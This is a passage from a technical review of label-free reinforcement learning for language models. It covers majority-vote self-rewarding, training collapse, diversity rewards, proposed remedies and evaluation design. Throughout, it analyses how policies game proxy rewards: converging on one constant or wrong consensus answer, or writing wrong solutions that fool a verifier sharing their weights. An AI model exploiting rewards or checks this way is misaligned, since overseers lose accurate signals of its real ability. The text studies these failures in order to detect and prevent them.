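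The effect can be large. Suppose the bias adds α × log(probability under the untrained model) to the reward. As in the earlier formula for sharpening, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β then raises each original probability to a power, here 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the probability ratio between two equally good jokes that start at 30% and 10% grows from 3:1 to 9:1.

The human bias differs from a reward for resembling the model's own samples because it comes from a fixed set of judgements, which also contain real information about quality. In this calculation, the ratio stops at 9 to 1. A self-referential reward contains no information about readers, and its target changes as the model trains. Recalculating both the reward and the KL penalty from the trained policy would raise the ratio to 81 to 1 in the next round.

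*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random using those probabilities. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, with the stated probabilities adding little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt with a plain request to list all the answers, on questions with many correct ones. When the models could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the correct answers with an 8B Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original prompt.

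### Rewarding human-like text

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward text for resembling human writing. They train a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish human responses from the policy's. The policy's reward is the task reward multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the response.

Although this sounds like a typicality reward, it works against overused features. A perfect discriminator would score a feature as

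human frequency / (human frequency + model frequency)

In one experiment, a model trained only to maximize a judge's score gave more than half its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. If the share were exactly half, a discriminator that used only tone would score an ominous story 0.17 and any other story 0.64. The model would then score higher by writing fewer ominous stories, until their share matched the human 10%.

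The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25,000 prompts from Reddit. During training, a language model compared the generated stories with human ones, and a stronger model judged the final results. The combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better but produced the least variety across 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety but reduced the gain in quality.

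When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's response lengths swung widely. Results were steadier when they gave it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The method needs human writing and can only preserve the variety in that writing.

### Rewarding difference

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward variety directly in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. Their method, PPR-GDE, trains models to play characters. A judge compares pairs of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a pair counts only if both verdicts agree. Each response also earns a bonus for its distance from the average embedding of its subgroup, rescaled so that the farthest response gets 1 and the closest gets 0.

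This reward is nearly the reverse of Latent-GRPO's. Unlike Latent-GRPO's, it gives every response a bonus of 0 if the distances in a subgroup are almost equal, so the rescaling cannot magnify trivial differences.

The table shows the average number of clusters of meaning among the responses.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
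| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the clusters that GRPO had lost. It also scored higher than GRPO on matching the character's style with all three models. On the 1.5B model, its responses fell into more clusters of meaning than GRPO's but used a smaller share of distinct two-word phrases (0.55 against 0.63).

Variety sometimes rose while quality fell. When Cao and colleagues replaced the paired comparisons with ordinary numerical scores but kept the bonus, the 3B model's responses spread over 7.67 clusters, more than twice as many as before training, but its style score fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The distance bonus rewards a response equally whether it differs from the others because it is original or because it has drifted away from the character.

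## Which remedies delay or prevent collapse?

Researchers have tried to break the feedback loop in majority-vote training by stopping training early, giving less weight to doubtful votes, and taking labels from a source other than the current policy. Most of these remedies delay collapse, but under nearly all of them a model that gives the same answer to every problem would still earn the full reward.

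### Stopping early or fixing the labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies for the collapse of their majority-vote method, SRT, on the DAPO problems. The simplest was to stop training before the collapse. They chose the stopping point by measuring accuracy on a held-out 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the chosen model was close to its best on each.

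A set of 174 problems can be used to detect a collapse but is too small to rank checkpoints near the peak. With one attempt per problem and accuracy around 40%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. Early stopping also needs labels, which could be used for training instead. Some of Rahman and colleagues' models improved greatly with only eight labelled problems, so a fair test would compare early stopping with training on the 174 problems.

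The second remedy keeps the labels constant throughout training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B votes once on each problem before training begins, and the stored answers serve as labels. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and accuracy was comparable. Always answering 1 now earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Stored answers are also harder to exploit than Zhao and colleagues' frozen certainty scorer.

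The drawback is that the untrained model's mistakes stay in the labels. A policy that learned the labels perfectly would repeat every wrong majority answer in the training set. Fixed labels also lose the corrections observed by He et al. and Wilson et al., where training turned some wrong majority answers into right ones.

The third remedy is to train on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected one such subset by the untrained model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, and another by how often the model gave its most common answer, which does not. The model did not collapse in three passes over either subset, and its accuracy matched that of gold training on the whole dataset. Three passes take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as SRT ran for on the full dataset before performance declined. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on the same subsets either.

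The average reward on the easy problems quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this left too little training signal for the model to learn to exploit the reward, but they warn that longer training could still cause collapse. He and colleagues found that very small training sets prevented collapse, so training on a random third of DAPO would help show whether the problems need to be easy or whether a smaller dataset is enough.

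### Giving less weight to doubtful votes

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating the labels but relies less on the most common answer. It treats every sampled answer as a possible label, computes the GRPO advantages under each one, and averages them, giving more common answers more weight. The weights follow a bell curve whose width σ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four answered 15, two answered 12 (the correct answer) and two answered 9. If the curve is centred on full agreement, these answers get weights of about 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The combined advantage is +0.18 for 15 and −0.18 for the other two, compared with +1 and −1 under a plain vote. For this group, RESTRAIN therefore still reinforces 15 and penalises the correct answer, but less than a fifth as strongly as the vote does. If three rollouts had answered 12 and only one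 had answered 9, the advantages would be +0.13 for 15, −0.08 for 12 and −0.30 for 9.

RESTRAIN also has two rules for prompts with little agreement:

- If no answer appears at least three times in 16 rollouts, every reward becomes 0 and every advantage is reduced by 1, so all 16 responses become less likely.
- Each prompt's update is scaled by how much the untrained model agreed with itself on that prompt. This weight never changes.

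The first rule discourages guessing, but it also rewards agreement. On average, its update reduces the chance that fewer than three rollouts agree, and a policy can achieve that by settling on any answer, correct or not.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and compared RESTRAIN with TTRL (Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method) and two of the SRT remedies. The last two columns separate the four mathematics benchmarks from the two science benchmarks.

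| Training | Average of six | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% |
| TTRL | 42.2% | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| SRT, easy problems | 42.8% | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| SRT, fixed labels | 43.1% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% | 60.6% |
| Gold rewards | 51.4% | 49.0% | 56.2% |

RESTRAIN nearly matches training on gold labels in the overall average only because it does better on science. On mathematics, the subject of the training data, it is about three points behind.

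The result also depends on finding the right settings. The table shows the six-benchmark average when only one setting changes.

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the bell curve, σ | 42.2% at 0.25 | 51.0% at 0.5 | 37.0% at 1 |
| Penalty for low agreement | 44.0% at 0.1 | 51.0% at 1 | 39.1% at 2 |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 42.5% at 2 | 51.0% at 3 | 43.0% at 5 |

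Every one of these changes removes most or all of the advantage over TTRL. Yu and colleagues compared the settings on the same labelled benchmarks that they use to report the final result. Someone without labels would have had no way of knowing that 0.5 was much better than 0.25, and the reported score probably overstates what the method would achieve on new tests. (The results for a threshold of eight votes are identical on all six benchmarks to those for removing the answer weights, so one set is probably a copying error.)

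### Watching for votes that change

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, look at how each problem's vote changes over time. They found that on many problems the correct answer wins some early votes and then disappears. Their signal is the *flip rate*, the share of a problem's last five votes in which the winning answer changed. It tends to rise while answers compete and to fall once one of them takes over. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

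- **Smaller updates.** A problem gets less weight while its winner keeps changing. The weight has to multiply the loss, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a factor applied to all the rewards in a group.
- **Protection for runners-up.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns some reward.
- **Skipped updates.** If a problem was once contested but one answer now dominates, the algorithm skips its update 70% of the time, for up to a quarter of the problems in a step.

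None of these rules distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. In the group of eight, the answers 12 and 9 each have a quarter of the votes, so both would be protected. A wrong answer that wins every vote from the start has a flip rate of zero, and the method does little to stop it.

Lin and colleagues trained on the test problems themselves, with up to 60 passes over each AIME set and 30 over AMC and MATH-500 (about 1,900 steps for MATH-500). Compared with TTRL, their method raised average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

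The effect on individual problems was larger. Lin and colleagues call a problem degraded if the model's accuracy on it fell by more than about 15 to 20 points, depending on its starting accuracy. For the Llama model on MATH-500, TTRL degraded 60.2% of the problems and TTRL-Guard degraded 28.0%. The share of problems that the model solved reliably throughout training was 2.8% with TTRL and 32.0% with TTRL-Guard.

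These figures are inconsistent with the reported accuracy. Given the group sizes and the average fall in each group, the Llama model's accuracy at the end of training could have been at most about a third with TTRL and about half with TTRL-Guard, but the main results list 52.1% and 57.3%. Those results may come from earlier checkpoints, in which case the checkpoints were probably chosen using gold labels. Lin and colleagues also compared thresholds on labelled MATH-500 problems, and acknowledge that settings tuned on one dataset may harm performance on another.

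A reward for novelty would address the loss of variety more directly. According to Yu and colleagues, EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), adds one to encourage exploration. But if the bonus rewards unusual reasoning, a model can earn it with many different arguments for the same wrong answer. A bonus for unusual answers would work against the vote, and Ding's experiment with a bonus for balanced answers showed that variety among answers does not guarantee accuracy.

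### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the labels from a second source. In the first version of the method, another model (Qwen3-32B) rewrites each question without changing its meaning. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of one wording should then lose its reward.

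In the second version, the labels come from a *teacher*, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the policy's, a share that falls to 0.01% by the end of training. The teacher samples eight responses of its own to each problem, and their majority answer becomes the label. A third version combines the teacher with rephrased questions.

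The first version stayed stable on the MATH training set but collapsed on DAPO, while the second was stable on both. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Policy's own vote | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 48.5% |
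| Both | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Gold answers | 83.6% | 52.9% |

Rephrasing helps little here because the same model answers both versions. If it misunderstands the mathematics, it will probably make the same mistake twice, and a policy that always answers 1 gets full reward for both. Even on MATH, swapping the labels added only one percentage point for Qwen3-8B-Base, which reached 81.2% on MATH-500 with swapped labels and 80.2% when it trained on both sets of questions with ordinary votes.

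The slow teacher works better, but the runs lasted only about 300 steps on DAPO, too short to show whether it prevents collapse. With the stated schedule, the untrained model would still make up about a fifth of the teacher's weights at that point. If the same schedule were stretched over 3,000 steps, almost nothing of the untrained model would remain, and the teacher could follow the policy to a shared wrong answer. A fixed teacher would avoid this, but it scored slightly lower on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B-Base, at 78.0% against 80.6% for the moving teacher.

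### Two models that label each other's answers

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once. Each model answers every problem 12 times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model. In the strongest version, Co-RL+, the models come from different families and one of them sees rephrased questions. The 3B Qwen2.5 model trained with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the 7B model trained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both pairs made two passes over the harder MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

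| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Co-RL+ | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The difference in stability is larger than these averages suggest. By the end of training, TTRL had collapsed on the two larger models, and Co-RL led by about 22 points on MATH-500. The main results show a gap on that test of only 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.6 for the Llama model, so those TTRL scores must come from before the collapse. Yang and colleagues say this is the case for another model, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, where they used TTRL's best checkpoint. This favors TTRL, because finding that checkpoint requires gold labels.

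Co-RL trains two models, which doubles the training compute, but this does not explain its gain. Yang and colleagues also trained both models separately with TTRL and pooled their votes, using the same number of test attempts. The pair trained with Co-RL still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

Their theory covers a problem with two possible answers. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the chances that models A and B answer correctly. Trained alone, each model moves towards whichever answer it already favours. When the models label each other's answers and learn at the same rate, both end up right if

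*p*_A + *p*_B > 1

and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which model A is right 90% of the time and model B 20% of the time on half the problems, with the roles reversed on the other half. Each model alone would end up right on half the problems. If they exchanged labels, both would end up right on all of them, because their probabilities of being right sum to 1.1 on every problem. But if every probability were 0.1 lower, the sum would be 0.9 and both models would end up wrong on every problem, even though each alone would still get half right. A weaker partner can therefore pull a stronger model towards the wrong answer. Exchanging labels helps when the models' combined accuracy is high enough on most problems, but the theory does not guarantee protection against mistakes they share.

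### Do the added voters make different mistakes?

Yang and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes by giving 500 MATH problems to pairs of untrained models. They used Cohen's κ, which here is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same problems. Two samples from Qwen2.5-3B had a κ of 0.56. Pairing that model with Llama-3.2-3B lowered it to 0.38.

A simple calculation shows how much such correlations matter. Suppose there are two possible answers and each voter is right 60% of the time. Some problems fool every voter, and on the rest the voters make independent mistakes. If 20% of the problems fool everyone, each voter must be right 75% of the time on the others to average 60%. The correlation between any two voters is then

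(0.8 × 0.75² − 0.6²) / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

For a correlation of 0.56, about 27% of the problems have to fool everyone. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Voters | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.38 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| 63 | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 73% |

Going from 15 voters to 63 raises majority-vote accuracy by 16 points if the voters' errors are independent, but by almost nothing if the errors are correlated. Using voters that get fewer of the same problems wrong raises the maximum accuracy that voting can reach, while drawing more samples from the same model does not.

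The calculation is too pessimistic for mathematics, where two models can both be wrong but give different answers. Two samples from Qwen2.5-3B were both wrong on 37.4% of the problems and gave the same wrong answer on 4.4%. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were both wrong on nearly as many, 37.0%, but gave the same wrong answer on only 2.4%.

These measurements were taken before training, and training on each other's votes makes models more alike. At the end of the runs, two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of their majority answers, two from different families on 68.4%, and the Co-RL+ pairs on 60.4%. Across 12 runs, those with less agreement tended to have larger gains over TTRL. Agreement would have to be tracked for much longer to show whether the models stay different or only converge more slowly.

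### Checking the vote

A verifier can reject a majority answer without producing a better one. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the policy's majority answer to a problem becomes the proposed label, and the same policy then checks the solutions that reached that answer. The problem stays in the training set only if most of these checks are positive.

Suppose half the majority answers are right, and the filter keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the remaining labels are right. If the policy learns to write wrong solutions that pass 90% of the time, that share falls to 50%, the same as without the filter. The verifier shares its weights with the policy, so it has the same weaknesses as other model-written judgements.

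Lin and colleagues tested CoVerRL on their three models and measured average accuracies of 27.6%, 43.3% and 58.0%. It scored 0.4 to 3.5 points higher than TTRL on each model, but lower than TTRL-Guard.

An external tool offers more independent evidence. Lin and colleagues cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses such tools to deal with wrong majority votes. A program that redoes a calculation can catch an arithmetic slip even if every rollout made it, but not a misreading of the question if the policy writes the program from the same misreading.

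### A stable run or a safe reward?

A run can look stable for a long time before it fails. When Yu and colleagues removed the fixed prompt weights from RESTRAIN, accuracy held up for about 1,500 steps and then dropped sharply, so a 1,400-step experiment would not have shown the failure. When they instead recalculated the weights during training, the model collapsed after about 100 steps. The full method was still improving when the version without weights failed, but agreement on a wrong answer can also maximise its reward.

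The table separates how long each remedy lasted from whether it removes the incentive to collapse.

| Remedy | What happened within the run | Would one answer to every problem still earn full reward? | Use of gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Stopped near the peak | Yes | Choosing when to stop |
| Fixed labels | Stable where SRT collapsed | No, but repeating the stored mistakes would | None needed for the labels |
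| Easiest third of DAPO | No collapse in three passes (about 1,090 steps) | Yes | Choosing one of the two subsets |
| RESTRAIN | No collapse after more than 1,500 steps | Yes | Comparing settings on the test benchmarks |
| TTRL-Guard | 28% of problems degraded for Llama after 30 passes over MATH-500 | Yes | Comparing thresholds on MATH-500 |
| Rephrased questions | Stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO | Yes | Monitoring training on MATH test problems |
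| Slow teacher | No collapse in about 300 steps on DAPO | Yes, once the teacher gives that answer too | Monitoring training on MATH test problems |
| Co-RL | No collapse in two passes over MATH | Yes, if both models give it | Choosing a checkpoint for at least one TTRL baseline |

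## What long evaluation would detect the failure?

A model may show no collapse only because its training ended before collapse appeared. The table lists the main label-free runs and, where known, the number of rollouts used for training.

| Run | Model | Length | Main measures | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues), AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80 passes, 77,000 rollouts | Accuracy on the training problems | A later decline |
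| SRT (Shafayat and colleagues), DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | At least 1,200 steps, 614,000 rollouts | Accuracy on three competition tests, reward, KL divergence | Drops of a few points, since each AIME has only 30 problems |
| Intuitor (Zhao and colleagues), MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | About 58 updates | Accuracy on mathematics and code | A later decline |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings, DAPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 1,000 steps, 510,000 rollouts | Accuracy, reward accuracy, entropy, length | Different problems ending with the same answer |
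| Rahman and colleagues, majority vote, science | Qwen2.5-3B | At least 496 updates, 254,000 rollouts | Accuracy over 16 attempts, pass@k up to 16 | Loss of answers found less than once in 100 attempts |
| Latent-GRPO, several datasets | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Two passes | Accuracy | Loss of diversity, or a later decline |
| Slow teacher (Co-rewarding), DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | About 300 steps | Accuracy | Collapse after step 300 |
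| RESTRAIN, DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | More than 1,500 steps | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Weaker results on tests not used for tuning |
| Wilson and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Qwen3-4B-Base | 26 steps, 106,000 rollouts | Accuracy, maj@64, pass@64, gradients | Any slow collapse |
| Zhong, questions about the model | Qwen3.5-2B | 600 steps, 38,000 rollouts | Answers to 62 held-out prompts every 50 steps | Loss of accuracy |

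SRT's accuracy was still near its peak after 200,000 rollouts, and three of the other runs ended well before that point. The largest model that Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse had only 14 billion parameters, so these experiments provide little evidence about much larger models.

### Runs and controls

A test of a new label-free reward on DAPO, with 16 problems and 32 rollouts per step as in the SRT run, should include plain majority voting as a positive control, because it collapsed in that setting. If majority voting does not collapse when rerun, a stable run with the new reward is very weak evidence that the reward prevents collapse.

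A run of 2,400 steps would use about 1.2 million rollouts and last four times as long as SRT took to pass its peak. If the plain vote collapses later than expected, every run should last at least twice as many steps as the plain vote took to collapse. Otherwise, a remedy that only delays the failure could appear to prevent it.

| Reward | Training problems | Seeds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label-free reward | All | 5 | To see whether it fails, and how often |
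| New label-free reward | 512 and 32 | 3 each | To see whether the result depends on dataset size |
| Gold answers | All | 3 | To separate the effect of the missing label from that of long training |
| Plain majority vote | All | 3 | To confirm that this set-up can produce a collapse |
| Randomly shuffled votes | All | 3 | To measure gains that need no information from the reward |

All runs should take the same number of steps. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps and testing every second one gives 24 points on each curve. The researchers can later test the skipped checkpoints wherever accuracy changes quickly.

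Three seeds are enough to catch a failure that happens in nearly every run, but three clean runs don't rule out a less frequent one. A reward that collapses in 63% of runs would still produce three clean runs about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, ten clean runs would lower the highest plausible collapse rate to 26%, and 30 would lower it to just below 10%. He et al. used three seeds when they found that training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always did. If dataset size made no difference and three of the six runs were going to collapse, all three would be in the 512-problem group one time in 20. Their runs on larger datasets also support an effect of dataset size, which makes the result more convincing than the six runs alone.

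### The audit set

Researchers should not use the audit set to choose settings, decide when to stop training or pick the checkpoint to report. If they need labels for those decisions, they should set aside a separate tuning set. Some audit problems should come from the same source as the training data and be checked for duplicates. Others should cover subjects outside the training domain, such as science and programming if the model trains on mathematics.

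Another useful test is a set of about 200 short questions from unrelated fields, each with a different answer. A model that gives the same answer to every question can get at most one right. This detects a constant answer more directly than a mathematics test, where many problems may have the same small whole number as their answer.

At each checkpoint, the researchers should record:

- the proxy reward and the accuracy on the same prompts
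- the share of prompts that receive the most common answer
- response length, and the share of responses that hit the length limit
- repetition, for example by how far a standard compression program shrinks the text
- KL divergence from the untrained model on a fixed set of prompts, so that runs on different datasets are comparable
- the share of wrong responses whose working contains the correct answer

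The last measure would have helped with the run in which Rahman and colleagues' model derived the right amount of sucrose and then answered 0, because it distinguishes a model that has lost a skill from one that has learned to write a wrong final answer.

Sampling temperature also affects how much lost variety an evaluation can detect. He and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1 but tested at 0.6. A lower temperature favours tokens that are already likely, so it hides some of the untrained model's variety, and therefore some of the variety lost in training. Testing at the training temperature avoids this.

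### How many problems?

Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints. If the model answers *n* problems once at the first checkpoint and *n* different problems once at the second, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/*n* + 0.55 × 0.45/*n*)

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 400 problems and 1.7 with 1,600, so the fall is about 1.4 standard errors in the smaller test and 2.9 in the larger one. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the smaller test would detect the fall only about 30% of the time and the larger one about 82%.

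Testing both checkpoints on the same problems helps, because hard problems then lower both scores alike. Drawing several answers per problem also reduces the noise. If the model answers each of *n* problems *m* times at each checkpoint, the variance of the measured fall is

(*D* + *S*/*m*)/*n*

Here *D* is the variance across problems of the true fall in success rate. *S* is the sampling noise, the average over problems of *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are a problem's success rates before and after.

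For example, suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Further training leaves the first rate unchanged and lowers the second to 20%, so the average falls from 60% to 55%. Then *D* is 0.0025 and *S* is 0.275. The table gives this fall in standard errors.

| Test | 400 problems | 1,600 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems, one answer each | 1.4 | 2.9 |
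| Different problems, 16 answers each | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Same problems, one answer each | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Same problems, four answers each | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Same problems, 16 answers each | 7.1 | 14.3 |

In this example, four answers to each of 400 problems are almost as informative as one answer to each of 1,600 problems. Using fewer problems is convenient because each one needs a trusted label, while extra answers take only computing time.

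Label-free training can produce a much less convenient pattern, because it pushes each problem towards all right or all wrong. Suppose the model starts by solving every problem 60% of the time, and ends by always solving 55% of them and never solving the rest. The average fall is again five points, but *D* is now 0.2475. With 400 problems, the fall can never exceed about 2.0 standard errors, however many answers the model gives. With 1,600 it can reach 4.0. More answers cannot replace more problems here. (They can if the only question is whether the model got worse on these particular problems, because *D* then drops out.)

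He et al. tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, 100 problems in total, and sampled 32 answers per problem. With the three tests pooled, a five-point fall would be 4.7 standard errors in the gradual example but only 1.0 in the all-or-nothing one. This design could detect a large collapse but could easily miss a modest one.

Choosing the peak after seeing the scores causes another error. Suppose the model in the gradual example answers 400 problems once at each of 24 checkpoints, and its true accuracy never changes. The highest of the 24 scores will be about 3.8 points too high on average, so accuracy will seem to peak and then fall. Researchers can avoid this by finding the peak with half of the audit set and measuring the fall with the other half.

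An audit set of 1,600 problems, with four responses to each, could be split into halves of 800. In each half, a five-point fall would be 5.3 standard errors in the gradual example and 2.6 in the all-or-nothing one. Testing 24 checkpoints on the full set would take about 154,000 responses, an eighth of the number used in training.

Rare correct answers need a separate test with more attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 32 attempts will all fail, but only an 8% chance that 256 attempts will. Drawing 256 answers to each of 200 hard problems at five checkpoints would add 256,000 responses, about a fifth of the training total.

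The researchers should select those hard problems with one batch of samples and measure the starting pass@k with a fresh batch. SCP-Hard, the science test used by Rahman and colleagues, contains problems that two untrained models each solved exactly once in 16 attempts. One success in 16 overstates a model's true solve rate on some of these problems and understates it on others, so scores on such a set can shift when the same model is tested again.

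Changes in the majority answer need the same caution, so Wilson and colleagues compared the changes they observed with those caused by resampling alone. Without that baseline, a chance switch between two nearly tied answers would look like an effect of training.

### Alarms that need no labels

Evaluators can calculate several warning signs without knowing the correct answers, but most of these signs also appear when training goes well. In He and colleagues' runs on 32 DAPO problems, agreement approached its maximum both with randomly chosen problems, where the gold reward stayed high, and with deliberately misleading ones, where the majority answers were wrong.

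| Reading | Harmless cause | Harmful cause | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rollouts agree | The model can solve the problems | It has settled on wrong answers | Accuracy on the audit set |
| Many prompts get the same answer | Many of the true answers are the same | The model is ignoring the question | Questions that all have different answers |
| Responses get shorter | The model finishes before the length limit | It skips necessary work | Accuracy with a longer limit |
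| KL divergence rises | The model is learning | It is drifting into odd text | The gold run, and samples of the text |

The most useful of these is the share of prompts that receive the most common answer, because it takes little compute and is precise. If that share rose from 3% to 6% across 1,600 different prompts, the change would be about 4.1 standard errors. This measure would not detect a model that gives varied wrong answers, like Ding's small network with the entropy bonus.

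Even with labels, a growing gap between proxy reward and accuracy is not enough to show harm. Suppose that, on average, 60% of rollouts match the majority answer, accuracy is 45%, and the majority answer is right on 60% of the problems. If training makes all rollouts give the original majority answer, the reward rises to 100% and accuracy to 60%. The gap grows from 15 points to 40 even though the model has become more accurate.

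A better test is whether accuracy falls while the reward holds steady or rises. The researchers should write the rule down before training, for example that accuracy must fall at least five points from its peak while the reward is no lower than it was at that peak. If accuracy falls by a similar amount in the gold run, the missing label is probably not the main cause.

### The Model Collapse Step

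The *Model Collapse Step*, which He and colleagues use to measure a model's suitability for reinforcement learning, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority voting. They found that it predicted the gains from gold rewards at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024, a measure that requires no training.

The comparison covers only seven models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven values were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These form two groups, so a strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the groups and be of little use for identifying the best model within either group. With only seven points, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99.

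The reported saving in computation is 5.6-fold. Gold training on about 17,000 problems, with eight responses to each problem of up to 7,000 tokens per response, would take 6.66 billion tokens for the seven models. The collapse runs lasted 662 steps in all and, at 32 problems per step, would take 1.19 billion tokens.

The figure of 32 problems per step is doubtful, because the paper's default is 64 and the same experiment tried mini-batches of 64, which would not fit in a batch of 32. At 64, the collapse runs would need 2.37 billion tokens and the saving would be 2.8-fold. A short run with gold rewards would also be a fairer comparison than a full pass over the data, because its early progress might predict later progress with just as little compute.

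The saving depends on stopping the run at the collapse, and researchers need the correct answers to know when that happens, although He and colleagues claim that the measure needs no labels. One label-free substitute would be the step at which the model gives the same answer to more than half of all prompts. Somebody would first have to check that this ranks models in the same order as the original measure.

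The 1% threshold makes the measure poor at detecting failure during a run. Once all the rollouts for each problem agree, the rewards for a problem are either all right or all wrong, so reward accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A model must then get more than 99% of the problems wrong to count as collapsed. Yang, Xia and colleagues' AIME run ended with near-complete agreement and 22% accuracy, so it would never have counted as a collapse.

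The threshold would fail completely on multiple-choice training data. A model that answered A to every four-option question would be right about a quarter of the time, so its reward accuracy would settle near 25%. He and colleagues call their measure robust to multiple choice because guessing cannot inflate it the way it inflates pass@k. Their criticism of pass@k is fair, but their measure works only if no single answer is correct for more than 1% of the training problems.

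### Gains that do not come from the reward

A rise in accuracy does not show that the reward taught the model anything. According to Rahman and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes match gold rewards, and warned that methods that succeed on one model family often fail on another. Zhao and colleagues found that a random reward severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so the effect of such a reward does vary between models.

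Rahman and colleagues' own results show how easily MATH-500 scores can rise. With eight training problems and gold rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.3 points on MATH-500 from science problems and 32.1 from mathematics problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles added 21.0 points. Some of the improvement may be real transfer between subjects, but much of it could come from learning to finish responses and format answers correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 7.3 points from science problems.

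Shuffling the votes provides a control for these effects. At each step, the algorithm computes the majority-vote rewards, then randomly reassigns them among the rollouts in the same group. A group with five rewards of 1 and three of 0 still has five 1s and three 0s, so the updates stay about the same size, but the rewards no longer depend on the rollouts' answers. Each rollout's expected advantage is zero, so a single update made straight after sampling has no preferred direction. Any consistent gain must come from something other than the vote, such as GRPO's *clipping*, which limits how far repeated updates on the same rollouts can change their probabilities.

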